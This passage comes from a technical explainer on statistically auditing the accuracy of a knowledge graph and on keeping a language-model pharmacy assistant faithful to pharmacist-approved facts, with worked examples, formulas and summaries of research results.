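Here p is the accuracy they expect, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If about 85% of the approved facts are true and the pharmacy wants a margin of 5 percentage points,

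n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² = 195.9, or 196 facts

If 167 of the 196 facts turn out to be true, the pharmacy can report an accuracy of 85%, plus or minus 5 points, with 95% confidence. This means that if the pharmacy repeated the audit many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy.

| Expected accuracy | Facts for ±5 points | Facts for ±2 points | Facts for ±1 point |
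|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 85% | 196 | 1,225 | 4,899 |
| 95% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of facts to check, but the size of the graph hardly matters once it is large. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, an audit took about as long for 130 million facts as for 26 million. For a graph of 7,000 facts, the required sample would fall only from 196 to 191.

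### When the sample contains no errors

This calculation relies on the Wald interval, a standard textbook method:

sample accuracy ± z × √(sample accuracy × (1 − sample accuracy) / n)

The interval works badly when nearly every fact is true, as the pharmacy hopes will be the case after review. If auditors check 30 facts and find no errors, the sample accuracy is 100% and the margin of error is 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Marchesin and Silvello (2024) show in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* that this can happen with a graph that is only 90% accurate. In another of their examples, a sample of 55 facts with two errors gives an upper limit of 101.2%.

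They also simulated audits of facts from Yago, 99% of which are true. The Wald interval contained the true accuracy in only 20% of the audits, instead of the intended 95%. A sample of 30 such facts has a 74% chance of containing no errors (0.99³⁰), and auditors who stop after an error-free sample will wrongly conclude that the graph is perfect.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For each possible true accuracy p, the auditors work out how far a sample could plausibly stray from it, and they keep every value of p that fits the sample they drew. When all n facts are correct, the condition is

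1 − p ≤ z × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

which simplifies to p ≥ n / (n + z²). For 30 facts, the lower limit is 30 / 33.84, or 0.887, so the graph could still have an error rate of about 11%. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 380 facts without a single error.

### Checking several facts about each drug

Independent sampling scatters 196 facts across nearly as many drugs, and the auditors have to identify each one. Gao and colleagues reduce this work with two-stage weighted cluster sampling, where a cluster is all the facts about one entity. In the pharmacy it would work as follows:

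1. The auditors pick a drug at random, with a chance proportional to the number of approved facts about it.
2. They pick three to five of its facts at random, or take all of them if there are fewer.
3. They check those facts and calculate the share that is true.
4. They repeat this for more drugs and average the shares, giving each pick equal weight.
5. They calculate the interval and add more drugs if it is still too wide.

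Drugs with many facts need no extra weight in the average because the auditors are already more likely to pick them. Suppose a graph has nine true facts about one drug and one false fact about another. The auditors pick the first drug 90% of the time, so the expected average is 0.9, which is the graph's actual accuracy. If they picked the two drugs equally often, the expected average would be 0.5.

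The two timed sessions with film facts described earlier were audits of this kind. Independent sampling gave an accuracy estimate of 88% and clustered sampling gave 90%, both with margins of error just under 5 percentage points, but the clustered audit took 60% less time. It sampled up to ten facts per entity. In later simulations, three to five facts per entity was usually best, and ten or more could take longer than independent sampling.

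Biomedical experts also work faster when related items are grouped. Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, timed experts as they checked whether a program had linked terms in research abstracts to the right medical concepts. An item took 13 seconds on average when it had the same wording as the previous one and 25 seconds when it did not. Grouping 2,749 items saved an estimated 29% of the time compared with a random order. This estimate compares the same items in two orders, so it excludes the time spent on any extra items that a grouped sample needs for the same precision.

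### Errors that come in groups

Grouped samples often need extra facts because errors cluster. Checking five facts from the same misread leaflet reveals little more than checking one.

Statisticians measure this with the intracluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 when facts about the same drug are no more alike in accuracy than facts about different drugs, and 1 when each drug's facts are either all true or all false. With m facts per drug,

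effective sample size = facts checked / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the auditors check 300 facts, five from each of 60 drugs, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 3, so the sample gives the same precision as 100 independent facts. If 90% of the checked facts are true, the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 94%. Auditors who treated all 300 as independent would report an interval that is too narrow, 86% to 93%.

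The correlation also determines whether grouping saves time. At the film annotators' pace, 196 independent facts would take about 3.8 hours. With three facts per drug and a ρ of 0.1, the same precision takes 237 facts about 79 drugs, or 2.6 hours. With a ρ of 0.5, it takes 393 facts about 131 drugs, or 4.4 hours, so independent sampling would be faster.

Marchesin and Silvello adapt the Wilson interval to grouped samples by using the effective sample size in its formula. They tested this on DisGeNET, a graph of nearly three million links between genes and diseases, with simulated labels that made 90% of the facts true. The adjusted interval contained the true accuracy in 92% of audits, compared with 82% for the Wald interval, and needed an average of 120 facts instead of 118. In another simulation, where accuracy depended on the entity, leaving out the adjustment produced up to 150% more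 unreliable intervals.

The adjustment can fail for a well-reviewed graph, because auditors estimate ρ from the sample and can't do so if the sample contains no errors. A cautious pharmacy could then count each drug as a single observation. If all 300 facts about 60 drugs were correct, it would report a possible error rate of up to 6%, instead of the 1.3% it would get by treating the facts as independent.

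### Credible intervals

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval means that about 95% of the intervals from repeated audits would contain the true accuracy. The pharmacy will usually run only one audit, and the 95% is not the chance that the true accuracy lies inside that audit's interval, although people often read it that way. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) proposes Bayesian credible intervals, which can be read that way if one accepts their starting assumption.

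That assumption, called a prior, describes how likely each possible accuracy was before the audit. It has two numbers, a and b, which act like imaginary true and false facts. The auditors add the real results to them:

prior: Beta(a, b)
after the audit: Beta(a + true facts, b + false facts)

The interval is the shortest range that contains 95% of the resulting probability. When a and b are both 1, every accuracy is equally likely at the start. After 30 true facts and no false ones, the interval runs from 90.8% to 100%, so this method also allows for errors that the sample missed.

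Other values of a and b can also express ignorance, and they give slightly different intervals. The proposed method therefore calculates an interval from each of three such priors and stops the audit as soon as one interval is narrow enough. The table shows how many independently sampled facts the method needed on average for a margin of 5 points. DBpedia is a graph extracted from Wikipedia, and FactBench is a test set in which some facts are deliberately wrong.

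| Source of facts | True accuracy | Wald | Wilson | Best of three credible intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yago | 99% | 33 | 41 | 32 |
| NELL | 91% | 103 | 114 | 96 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 188 | 190 | 182 |
| FactBench | 54% | 382 | 378 | 378 |

The savings over the Wilson interval are modest and disappear when accuracy is near 50%. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy only under its own prior, so choosing the narrowest one after seeing the data makes the result slightly optimistic. The pharmacy could avoid this by fixing one prior in advance.

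A prior based on earlier knowledge saves much more work but carries more risk. When the priors for DBpedia came from two imagined similar graphs with accuracies of 80% and 90%, an audit with grouped facts needed an average of 63 facts instead of 222. But those priors had as much weight as 100 checked facts, even though nobody had checked any. If the pharmacy expects 90% accuracy, uses a prior of Beta(90, 10), and finds that only 45 of 60 sampled facts are true, the sample's accuracy is 75% but the combined estimate is 84%. A graph from a new extraction program or source should start with a neutral prior.

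### Sorting facts with language models before sampling

Auditors can also save work with stratified sampling, which means dividing the graph into groups of facts with similar accuracy and sampling each group in proportion to its size. Suppose 80% of the pharmacy's facts are in a group that is 98% true and the other 20% are in a group that is 33% true. Overall accuracy is still 85%, but facts vary less within the groups, on average, than across the whole graph, so about 92 facts give the same precision as 196 without groups.

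The difficulty is finding such groups before anyone has checked the facts. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, use language models for this. Four models judge every fact from memory, and the program averages their votes for each entity. It then sorts the entities into at most ten groups by their average vote. People check a sample from every group, and the estimate uses only their judgements:

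graph accuracy = sum of (group's share of the graph × accuracy people found in the group)

If the models sort the facts badly, the audit takes longer, but their mistakes do not enter the estimate. This matters because the models were inaccurate on their own. DeepSeek-V3 estimated that 47% of the DBpedia facts were correct, when 85% were.

The next table shows the estimated hours of human work needed for a margin of 5 points. The FactBench facts are a different selection from the one above.

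| Source of facts | True accuracy | No groups | Grouped by number of facts per entity | Grouped by model votes | Perfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 91% | 1.45 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 2.57 | 2.52 | 2.24 | 0.52 |
| FactBench | 28% | 2.89 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 1.18 |

The savings range from 11%, on DBpedia compared with grouping by number of facts, to 54%, on NELL compared with no groups. The last column uses the correct answers to form the groups, which no real audit could do. On DBpedia, the models fell far short of that result. Current models would probably sort the facts better than these older ones. The models' verdicts cost at most $7 per dataset, while the human checks cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

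Marchesin and colleagues had the models judge only 50,000 facts in graphs of 20 million, and trained small programs to imitate their judgments on the rest. This still saved up to 15%.

The estimate for DBpedia averaged 87% across 1,000 simulated audits, which was two points too high. One possible reason is that the audits stopped as soon as the interval was narrow enough. Samples that happen to contain few errors have narrower intervals, so audits tend to stop when the sample makes the graph look more accurate than it is. The pharmacy can reduce this effect by setting a minimum sample size in advance.

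It should also sort the facts with a different model from the one that screened the candidates, because the screening model has already approved nearly everything in the graph and would put almost all of it in the same group.

### Passing or failing a batch

Sometimes the pharmacy only needs to decide whether a batch of newly approved facts is good enough to release. Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling for this, which the US military originally used to check equipment on delivery. Inspectors check n items and pass the batch if at most c are faulty.

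To choose n and c, the pharmacy has to set an error rate it is happy with, an error rate it will not tolerate, and how often it can accept a wrong decision about each. Suppose it has a batch of 1,000 approved facts and wants the following:

- A batch with 1% false facts should pass at least 95% of the time.
- A batch with 5% false facts should pass at most 10% of the time.

Starting with c = 0, the pharmacy finds the smallest sample that would pass the bad batch at most 10% of the time, then checks whether the good batch would still pass often enough. If not, it raises c by one and tries again. The first value that works is c = 3, with a sample of 128 facts.

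**The rule: check 128 facts chosen at random from the batch, and pass it if no more than three are false.**

| False facts in the batch of 1,000 | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 97% |
| 30 (3%) | 45% |
| 50 (5%) | 10% |

Estimating an error rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points would take a sample of about 310 facts from the same batch. The pass-or-fail rule needs far fewer because it is only meant to separate good batches from bad ones. Batches with error rates between the two limits can either pass or fail.

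The chance that a batch that passes has fewer than 5% false facts depends on how common bad batches are, so it is not necessarily 90%. Suppose good batches have 1% false facts and bad ones have 5%. If half of all batches are bad, about 9% of those that pass will be bad, and if nine in ten are bad, 47% will be.

When a batch fails, the pharmacy should send all of it back for review, since correcting only the sample would leave most of the errors in place. It also should not keep drawing new samples from the same batch until one passes, because a batch with 5% false facts would have about a 26% chance of passing within three attempts.

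Auditors can fail a batch as soon as they find a fourth error. Under a sequential plan, they decide after every item whether to pass the batch, fail it or continue. Klie and colleagues simulated this with error-rate limits of 1% and 3%. On a language dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, the sequential plan needed an average of 92 sentences, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. On another dataset, the reduction was smaller, from 682 to 462, because the error rate of 2% was between the limits and so took longer to judge.

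The rule for the pharmacy assumes that auditors pick individual facts from across the batch. If they picked several facts about each drug, the probabilities in the table would no longer hold.

If the pharmacy also wants an updated accuracy for the whole graph, it can keep its earlier estimate and sample only the new facts. For example, 7,000 facts at 93% and 1,000 new ones at 80% give an overall accuracy of 91%. Gao and colleagues found that reusing an estimate this way reduced annotation work by up to 80%. However, when the first estimate was wrong by chance, the later ones stayed wrong for a long time. The method also assumes that the older facts have not changed.

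### Errors an audit can miss

All these calculations assume that the auditors judge every fact correctly. If they do not,

share judged true = accuracy × share of true facts they accept + (1 − accuracy) × share of false facts they accept

Suppose the graph is 93% accurate, and the auditors make errors at the same rates as the simulated experts described earlier, rejecting 10% of true facts and accepting 20% of false ones. They would judge 0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.20 ≈ 85% of the facts true. A larger sample would narrow the interval around 85% rather than bring the estimate closer to 93%.

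Errors that auditors share with the reviewers instead make the graph look more accurate than it is. A reviewer has already mistaken every approved false fact for a true one, and an auditor with the same training and source may well do the same. Klie and colleagues note that even datasets with high agreement between annotators can contain a noticeable share of errors. The auditors should therefore include people from outside the review team, and they should check some facts against a second, independent source, because a mistake in the drug label will otherwise pass both the review and the audit.

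An audit of approved facts also cannot find facts that are missing from the graph. If reviewers reject every warning that is hard to verify, measured accuracy may rise while the assistant becomes more dangerous. At the simulated experts' error rates, 27% of rejected candidates would be true, and checking a random sample of the rejected candidates would reveal this. To find facts the extraction program never proposed, someone has to take a random sample of drug labels, list the warnings in each and look for them in the graph.

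Rare errors are the hardest to find by sampling, even when their consequences are grave. Suppose five of 7,000 approved facts are errors that could kill a patient. They lower the graph's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a random sample of 196 facts has only a 13% chance of including any of them. The auditors would have to check about 45% of the graph for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Facts where a mistake could be fatal therefore need the second reviewer recommended earlier, whatever the audit finds.

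## Making the model keep to the approved facts

An audit measures how many approved facts are false, but customers read the assistant's answers, and some claims in those answers may not come from the graph. The error rate that customers face depends on both sources:

overall error = share of claims taken faithfully from the graph × the graph's error rate + remaining share × error rate of the remaining claims

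Suppose the assistant takes 90% of its claims faithfully from the graph. Reviewers as accurate as the simulated experts would leave 6.9% of the approved facts false. If 30% of the assistant's other claims are wrong,

0.90 × 6.9% + 0.10 × 30% = 6.2% + 3.0% = 9.2%, or about 9%

Claims from outside the graph make up a tenth of the total but a third of the errors. Perfect review would still leave an error rate of 3%, and a model that never departed from the graph would still have an error rate of 6.9%. With the recruited reviewers' graph, in which 17.5% of facts are false, the overall rate would be nearly 19%. In that case, the pharmacy would gain far more from better review than from a stricter model.

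These rates are per claim, and an answer often contains several claims. If an answer has five claims and their errors are independent, it has a 38% chance of including at least one error.

Holding the model strictly to the graph can also make its answers slightly worse, for example if 6.9% of the graph's facts are false but the model's memory is wrong only 5% of the time about common drugs. The argument for doing it anyway is that a pharmacist can find and correct a false triple in the graph, but can't correct an error in the model's memory that way.

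### Five ways to tie an answer to the graph

The table runs from the loosest method to the strictest way of wording an answer.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | The question and some approved triples | Free text | Nothing, though models usually follow the instruction | Little fluency; some coverage if the model may use only the triples |
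| Database query | The question and the schema | The query's result | The result comes from the graph, but the query may be wrong | Questions that the model cannot translate or the graph cannot answer |
| Restricted generation | The question and the paths around its entities | A path through the graph, then an answer | Every step of the path is an approved fact | Answers that need longer paths; control over how the model generates text |
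| Claim checking | A finished answer and the graph | The answer without its unsupported claims | Only as much as the checker can detect | True claims that the graph lacks; sometimes choppy text |
| Fixed templates | A triple and a sentence with gaps | The completed sentence | The wording always matches the triple | Stiff text; only the kinds of question that someone planned for |

We can compare them using the customer who takes 40 mg of simvastatin a day and asks about starting amlodipine. The approved graph contains (simvastatin, maximum daily dose with amlodipine, 20 mg).

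### Putting the facts in the prompt

In the simplest method, a program recognises the two drugs, looks up their triples and adds them to the prompt with an instruction to use nothing else. The model then writes the answer in its own words.

Canedo tested such an instruction on 125 questions. The six models scored 0.579 when given the right part of the graph and 0.005 when given an unrelated part. For 33 of the questions, even the right part lacked the full answer. Scores were 0.823 on questions that needed one step through the graph and 0.311 on those that needed three, though the two groups came from different test collections.

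The prompt also told the models to quote the triples they had used. In a test with four of the models, about 91% of the quoted triples matched one in the prompt. Some of the rest may have been loose rewordings. A pharmacy can easily have a program check each quoted triple against the graph and hold back any answer that cites a triple missing from the graph.

Extra facts did no measurable harm. Canedo kept each prompt at 50 triples and replaced every triple the answer didn't need with one about something else, and the score changed by only 0.003. Leaving out the needed triples lowered the score drastically, so the pharmacy should include everything it has approved about both drugs instead of selecting the most relevant facts. It should also write relation names in words, because formats that showed only a code, such as "P17" instead of "country", tended to do worse on one-step questions.

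A model can also depart from a fact while rewording it. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine open models sets of one to nine triples about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for sentences in four languages. Another model, Kimi K3, judged the sentences, and the table shows how often it found each kind of error. The ranges cover triples that the writing model had classed as true, false or fictional.

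| Error | Two large models | Three small models |
|---|---|---|
| Adds unsupported information | 0.6–0.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
| Leaves out a fact | 0.3–0.5% | 7.1–9.7% |
| Uses the wrong relation between the right entities | 0.7–1.3% | 4.1–6.1% |
| Reverses a relation | 0.4–0.8% | 2.6–2.9% |
| Adds or substitutes a wrong entity | 0.6–0.7% | 2.1–4.7% |

The small models might do better in a pharmacy that works only in English, because one of the four languages was Upper Sorbian, which they could barely write. But Kimi K3 was more lenient than the human annotators, so the true error rates may be higher.

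Kochelka and colleagues expected models to resist triples that contradicted what they had learned in training, but found only a slight effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness averaged 4.49 for true triples and 4.44 for ones with deliberately swapped entities. In one of the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout received a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote 1620, the correct year. But the same behavior could undo a pharmacist's correction if the model had learned an older dose limit. Telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative made almost no difference to the scores.

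### Having the model write a query

The model can instead translate the customer's question into a database query. For simvastatin and amlodipine, the query would amount to this:

find X where (simvastatin, maximum daily dose with amlodipine, X)

The database returns 20 mg. If a program displays that result directly, the model cannot change it, but if the model rewords it, the errors in the previous table can recur.

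The weak point is the translation of the question into a query. If a user asks for the maximum dose of simvastatin taken with another drug, a query for the maximum dose of simvastatin alone would return an approved fact that answers a different question. The model may also put only part of the question into the query and answer the rest from memory.

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with a request for American directors who have worked with a winner of the Oscar for Best Actor. Older systems look up the actors and directors in the graph but rely on the model to judge who is American. The model might include Tom Hooper, who is British. These systems also keep only a few entities at each step. If they keep three of the 97 winning actors, they lose every director who worked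 only with the other 94. In a pharmacy, the same shortcut could leave dangerous combinations off a list.

Liu and colleagues' system first finds the relations that lead to the directors, then a second set that leads to their nationality, and combines both in one query. To measure how much answers rely on the graph, they give an answer 1 point if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model filled in the rest from memory, and 0 if it comes from memory alone. The table shows the average score with GPT-4.1-mini, as a percentage. ToG and PoG are two of the older systems.

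| Questions | ToG | PoG | Liu and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ, mostly complex | 30.3 | 37.1 | 69.1 |
| WebQSP, mostly simple | – | 63.3 | 90.4 |

A score of 69.1 means that at least 31% of the answers depended partly or wholly on the model's memory. The system is designed to let the model answer alone when it cannot build a working query. A pharmacy should switch off that fallback and pass those questions to a pharmacist. At the same success rate, at least 31% of complex questions would then go to a pharmacist.

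Garrido-Merchán and Puente remove the language model from the answering stage. Their system stores extracted facts in Prolog, a logic programming language, in a file that an expert can read and correct. Prolog answers queries by applying its rules to those facts, and the same query always gets the same answer. However, someone has to write the query in Prolog, which few customers could do.

### Restricting generation to real paths

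A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Graph-constrained reasoning removes the candidates that would lead away from the graph. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, do this in four steps:

1. A program collects every path of up to two relations that starts from an entity in the question.
2. It writes the paths as text and stores them in a prefix tree, which shows what can follow any given beginning.
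3. A small language model writes ten paths, and at each token the program applies the rule below.
4. The small model adds a tentative answer to each path, and a larger model reads all ten and writes the final answer.

The rule in the third step is

adjusted score of a token = model's probability for it × (1 if the text still begins a stored path, otherwise 0)

Suppose the small model has generated "simvastatin → contraindicated with →" and the graph lists only clarithromycin as contraindicated with simvastatin. The model can continue with "clarithromycin", but "amlodipine" gets a score of 0 no matter how high a probability the model assigns it.

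The restriction applies only to the path, not to the small model's tentative answer or the larger model's final text. The method therefore guarantees real evidence, but the models can still draw a wrong conclusion from it.

Luo and colleagues checked whether the paths behind correct answers existed in the graph. With the restriction, all of them did. Without it, the system answered about as many CWQ questions correctly, but only 48.1% of those answers had a path that existed in the graph. In one example from WebQSP, the unrestricted model correctly answered that the American football player JaMarcus Russell comes from Mobile, Alabama, but its path gave Tampa as his birthplace. A pharmacist who checks only whether the assistant's answers are right would miss invented reasons like this one.

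The full system found at least one correct answer for 92.2% of WebQSP questions and 75.8% of CWQ questions when GPT-4o-mini wrote the final answers. Newer models would probably do better. The system took 3.6 seconds per question on WebQSP, compared with 16.1 for ToG. But the small model needed special training. Without it, the system's success rate on WebQSP was 28%, because a path can exist in the graph and still be irrelevant to the question. The pharmacy would also have to run the small model itself, since the method needs access to the token probabilities during generation.

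### Checking the finished answer

The assistant can also write freely, with a program checking its answer before the customer sees it. The program splits the answer into claims, looks up the triples about each one, and decides whether the graph supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't cover it. In *Reflexive Composition* (Mehta, 2025), the model rewrites answers with minor conflicts, and a person reviews serious ones.

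The benefit depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 come from the graph and 100 do not. The checker removes 80 of the 100, but also removes 45 of the 900 by mistake. This leaves 875 claims, 20 of them from outside the graph. With the earlier error rates, the overall error rate falls from 9.2% to 7.4%.

Checking each claim separately does not reveal what the answer left out. A checker may pass "You can take simvastatin with amlodipine" even though the sentence omits the 20 mg limit. Mehta's checker therefore also looks for missing details that the schema marks as essential, such as the date of an event. A pharmacy could check for missing dose and age limits in the same way.

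### Filling in fixed templates

For the strictest control over wording, a program inserts the facts into a sentence that someone has written in advance:

"The maximum daily dose of [drug] when taken with [other drug] is [dose]."

The program cannot reverse the relation or drop the dose. If the graph has 20 relations, the pharmacy needs about 20 such sentences, few enough for a pharmacist to approve every one. The approval then covers the words customers read as well as the facts behind them.

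The sentence does not state that 40 mg is too much, so somebody has to write another template that compares the two doses. Templates also sound mechanical and cannot respond to a worried customer or explain why two drugs interact. A reasonable compromise is to use templates for doses and contraindications and let the model write the rest of the answer.

### When the graph has no answer

When facts are missing, the assistant can decline to answer, answer from memory or try to fill the gap. In Canedo's test with no facts, a strict prompt mostly led it to decline. A reworded prompt had much the same effect, so the effect does not depend on one particular phrase.

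Abstaining means losing some correct answers. On Canedo's 43 harder questions, the models scored 0.427 from memory and 0.270 when they had to use the graph, which contained the answer to only 16 of the questions. *iQUEST* (2025) reports a similar loss on WebQSP, where the score of a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) fell from 46.5 to 30.5 with a knowledge graph. On the harder CWQ questions, however, the model's score rose from 10.2 to 14.8.

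Without a strict prompt, the result depends heavily on the model. In Canedo's test with the looser prompt and an unrelated part of the graph, GPT-5 scored 0.387 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027. A pharmacy that changes models should therefore repeat its tests, even if it keeps the same prompt and graph.

Some systems are built to produce an answer even when the graph doesn't contain one. When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, Luo and colleagues' system answered "Ken Barlow" because the graph did not include the actor. Such a system needs a separate way to abstain.

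Other systems have a language model generate the missing triple. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) warns that these triples may be wrong or out of date. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) tests such systems on graphs missing 20% or 40% of their key triples, and counts how many of the generated triples have no supporting passage. In the pharmacy, a generated triple is only a candidate fact, so it should go to the approval step, and the customer should get no answer based on it until it is approved.

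The pharmacy can run a similar test on a copy of its own graph. It deletes 100 facts, asks about each one and counts how often the assistant abstains, answers from memory or wrongly answers "no". It can also change the simvastatin limit from 20 mg to 15 mg in the copy. If the assistant still answers 20 mg, it is using its memory. Repeating this with many facts gives an estimate of the 90% in the error formula.

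### Mistakes that remain when every fact is true

The formula counts false claims, but an answer can also be bad when all its claims are true. Even if reviewers approved only true facts and the model never departed from them, four problems would remain.

The assistant may retrieve facts about the wrong entity. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats itching, but a customer can easily mistype one as the other. The answer would then be accurate, but about a drug the customer does not take. Stating the drug's name and purpose at the start of each answer gives the customer a chance to notice the mistake. The assistant may also retrieve the wrong relation for the right entity. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, Luo and colleagues' system followed a real path about the office she held and answered "Queensland" instead of South Brisbane.

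A model can also combine two true facts into a false conclusion. Paracetamol can be taken with simvastatin and with clarithromycin. A model that chains these two facts could conclude that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together, but that combination is contraindicated. Restricting generation to real paths does not prevent this, since each step is an approved fact. Luo and colleagues' illustration has the same flaw. It reasons that Alice could be Charlie's mother because she is married to Bob, who is Charlie's father, but she could also be Charlie's stepmother. The pharmacy could have pharmacists approve the kinds of chain that the assistant may use, as they approve facts.

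Conditions can disappear between the graph and the answer. The model may leave out the 20 mg limit when it rewords the facts, or the limit may never reach the model. Mehta's system allows 2,048 tokens for the prompt and drops the lowest-ranked facts if they don't all fit. If a permission and its dose limit are separate triples, the program should include both or neither.

Finally, the assistant may read a missing fact as "no". By default, Prolog returns "false" when it cannot prove a statement from its facts and rules, so it would return "false" for the wrongly rejected warning about propranolol and asthma. Similarly, a query for painkillers with no recorded warning about asthma returns both the safe ones and those nobody has checked.

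To avoid this, the assistant needs a third answer, "unknown", and it should give "no" only when an approved fact supports it. For common combinations, pharmacists could record that they looked for a warning in named sources and found none. The assistant can then tell the customer what the pharmacists checked.

### Reflexive Composition: from extraction to answer

Mehta's doctoral thesis at the University of Trento combines extraction, human review and answering in one system. A language model extracts triples according to a schema, and a program gives each one a confidence score. Triples above 0.85 enter the graph automatically. A person quickly reviews those between 0.6 and 0.85, with a suggested decision already filled in, and an expert examines the rest in detail. To answer a question, the system puts the relevant approved facts in the prompt, then checks the answer against them. Corrections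 go back into the graph.

In Mehta's main example, early news reports led the system to extract a triple stating that Donald Trump had died in the shooting at his July 2024 rally. The triple conflicted with an official statement, so the system sent it to a reviewer, who replaced it with one about an ear injury. When the model later wrote that Trump had suffered a fatal wound, the checker found that this conflicted with the corrected fact and again sent the conflict to a person.

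Of the extractions accepted in review, 7.7% were wrong. The suggested decisions may have contributed to these errors through automation bias, but Mehta did not test this.

One case study measures the effect on answers about recent events.

| Set-up | Answers that contradict established facts | F1 | Answers sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 28.4% | 0.61 | 43.6% |
| With retrieved documents | 19.7% | 0.68 | 36.2% |
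| With facts from the graph | 12.6% | 0.75 | 25.1% |
| Full system | 8.2% | 0.81 | 13.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the facts in the graph, and the rest came from the full system's checks and corrections. About one answer in seven still went to a person.

These figures need caution because Mehta's thesis is inconsistent about both the test and the results. In one place it describes the test as 100 questions about political and legal events, and in another as 50 questions about sport. It gives the F1 of the model alone as both 0.61 and 0.54. The abstract reports a 28.7% reduction in hallucinations, while the contradictions in the table fall by 71%.

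A second case study, on insecure and outdated computer code, had similar results. Factual accuracy rose from 66.1% for the model alone to 85.4% with facts from the graph and 90.1% with the full system. People and conventional programs built most of the graph from official security notices, so the study provides little evidence about reviewing facts that a model has extracted.

Neither study isolates the effect of human review. As with MAGG's gain in question answering, the comparison mixes several changes, since the graph differs from the retrieved documents in its structure as well as in having been reviewed. To separate the two, Mehta would have needed to run the same questions on the graph before and after the reviewers corrected it.

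## Keeping approvals valid as facts change and conflict

An approval records what a reviewer could establish from a given source on a given day. If the regulator later lowers a drug's dose limit, the old triple stays in the graph with a pharmacist's approval attached, and a model that keeps strictly to the graph will keep repeating it. The pharmacy therefore has to decide when to review each approved fact again.

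### When to look again

The right moment depends on how the fact changes.

| How the fact changes | Pharmacy example | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not | Propranolol is a beta-blocker | When someone reports an error, plus a check every few years |
| On a known schedule | The strains in this season's flu vaccine | On the date of the next change |
| Without notice | Dose limits, contraindications, whether a drug is on sale | When the source changes, and at least every three months |

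For scheduled changes, the reviewer can set an expiry date when approving a fact. If nobody renews the fact by then, the program stops supplying it to the model. Automatic expiry is a sensible default for permissions but dangerous for warnings, because an assistant that no longer receives a drug warning may treat the drug as safe. Warnings should stay in force past their review date until a pharmacist removes them.

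To detect changes made without notice, the provenance needs to include the source's version and date. A program can then compare each new label with the old one and send a fact back to reviewers if the passage supporting it has changed. The program will miss any change that the manufacturer has not yet added to the label, so the pharmacy should also follow the regulator's safety notices.

### Withdrawing a fact but keeping its history

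Deleting an outdated triple removes the evidence that would explain earlier answers, and the extraction program may propose the same triple again from an old leaflet. Wikidata deals with this through ranks and qualifiers, which are details such as dates that editors attach to a fact. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* describes three ranks:

- **Preferred** is for the most current value or the one with the most support, such as a city's present mayor.
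- **Normal** is the default and implies no judgement about accuracy. Former mayors keep this rank.
- **Deprecated** is for errors and for beliefs that were never true, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos.

A fact that used to be true should therefore get an end date, not the deprecated rank.

In a copy of this system, the program that supplies facts to the model has to check each fact's end date as well as its rank. A simple Wikidata query returns the preferred values, or the normal ones if there are no preferred ones, and leaves out their dates. Former mayors drop out of the results once an editor marks the new mayor as preferred. But a drug that leaves the market has no successor to mark as preferred, so if the pharmacy added an end date to (tazemetostat, available for, follicular lymphoma), a simple query would still return the triple as if it were current.

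Sometimes a reviewer suspects that a fact is out of date but cannot confirm it. Wikidata has a reason for deprecation for this case, which WikiDP's *likely not to reflect the current situation* defines as a value that is not clearly wrong but has probably become wrong because circumstances changed. In the pharmacy, this could be a "suspended" status, and the assistant would treat a suspended permission as unknown until a pharmacist had checked it.

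Editors do not always use these tools. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers of Wikipedia and Wikidata track their work, one editor complained that most new users never notice the ranks, and described dozens of edits in which people had left out the correct rank or deleted facts instead of deprecating them. In *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues found that only 0.4% of visual artworks in Wikidata had a recorded dispute about who made them, compared with 8.5% in a Dutch art-history collection. They suggest Wikidata's complicated procedures may explain the difference. The pharmacy could make this easier with a single "withdraw" button that prompts people to record whether the fact was never true or stopped being true, and when.

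### How Wikidata checks its edits

CIViC's editors review a record before accepting it, but Wikidata publishes most edits immediately and relies on volunteers, called patrollers, to find the bad ones afterwards. Bad edits can reach other products before patrollers find them. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 2017 in which someone vandalised the entry for Bulgaria, and iPhones then gave "Despacito", a pop song, as the country's national anthem.

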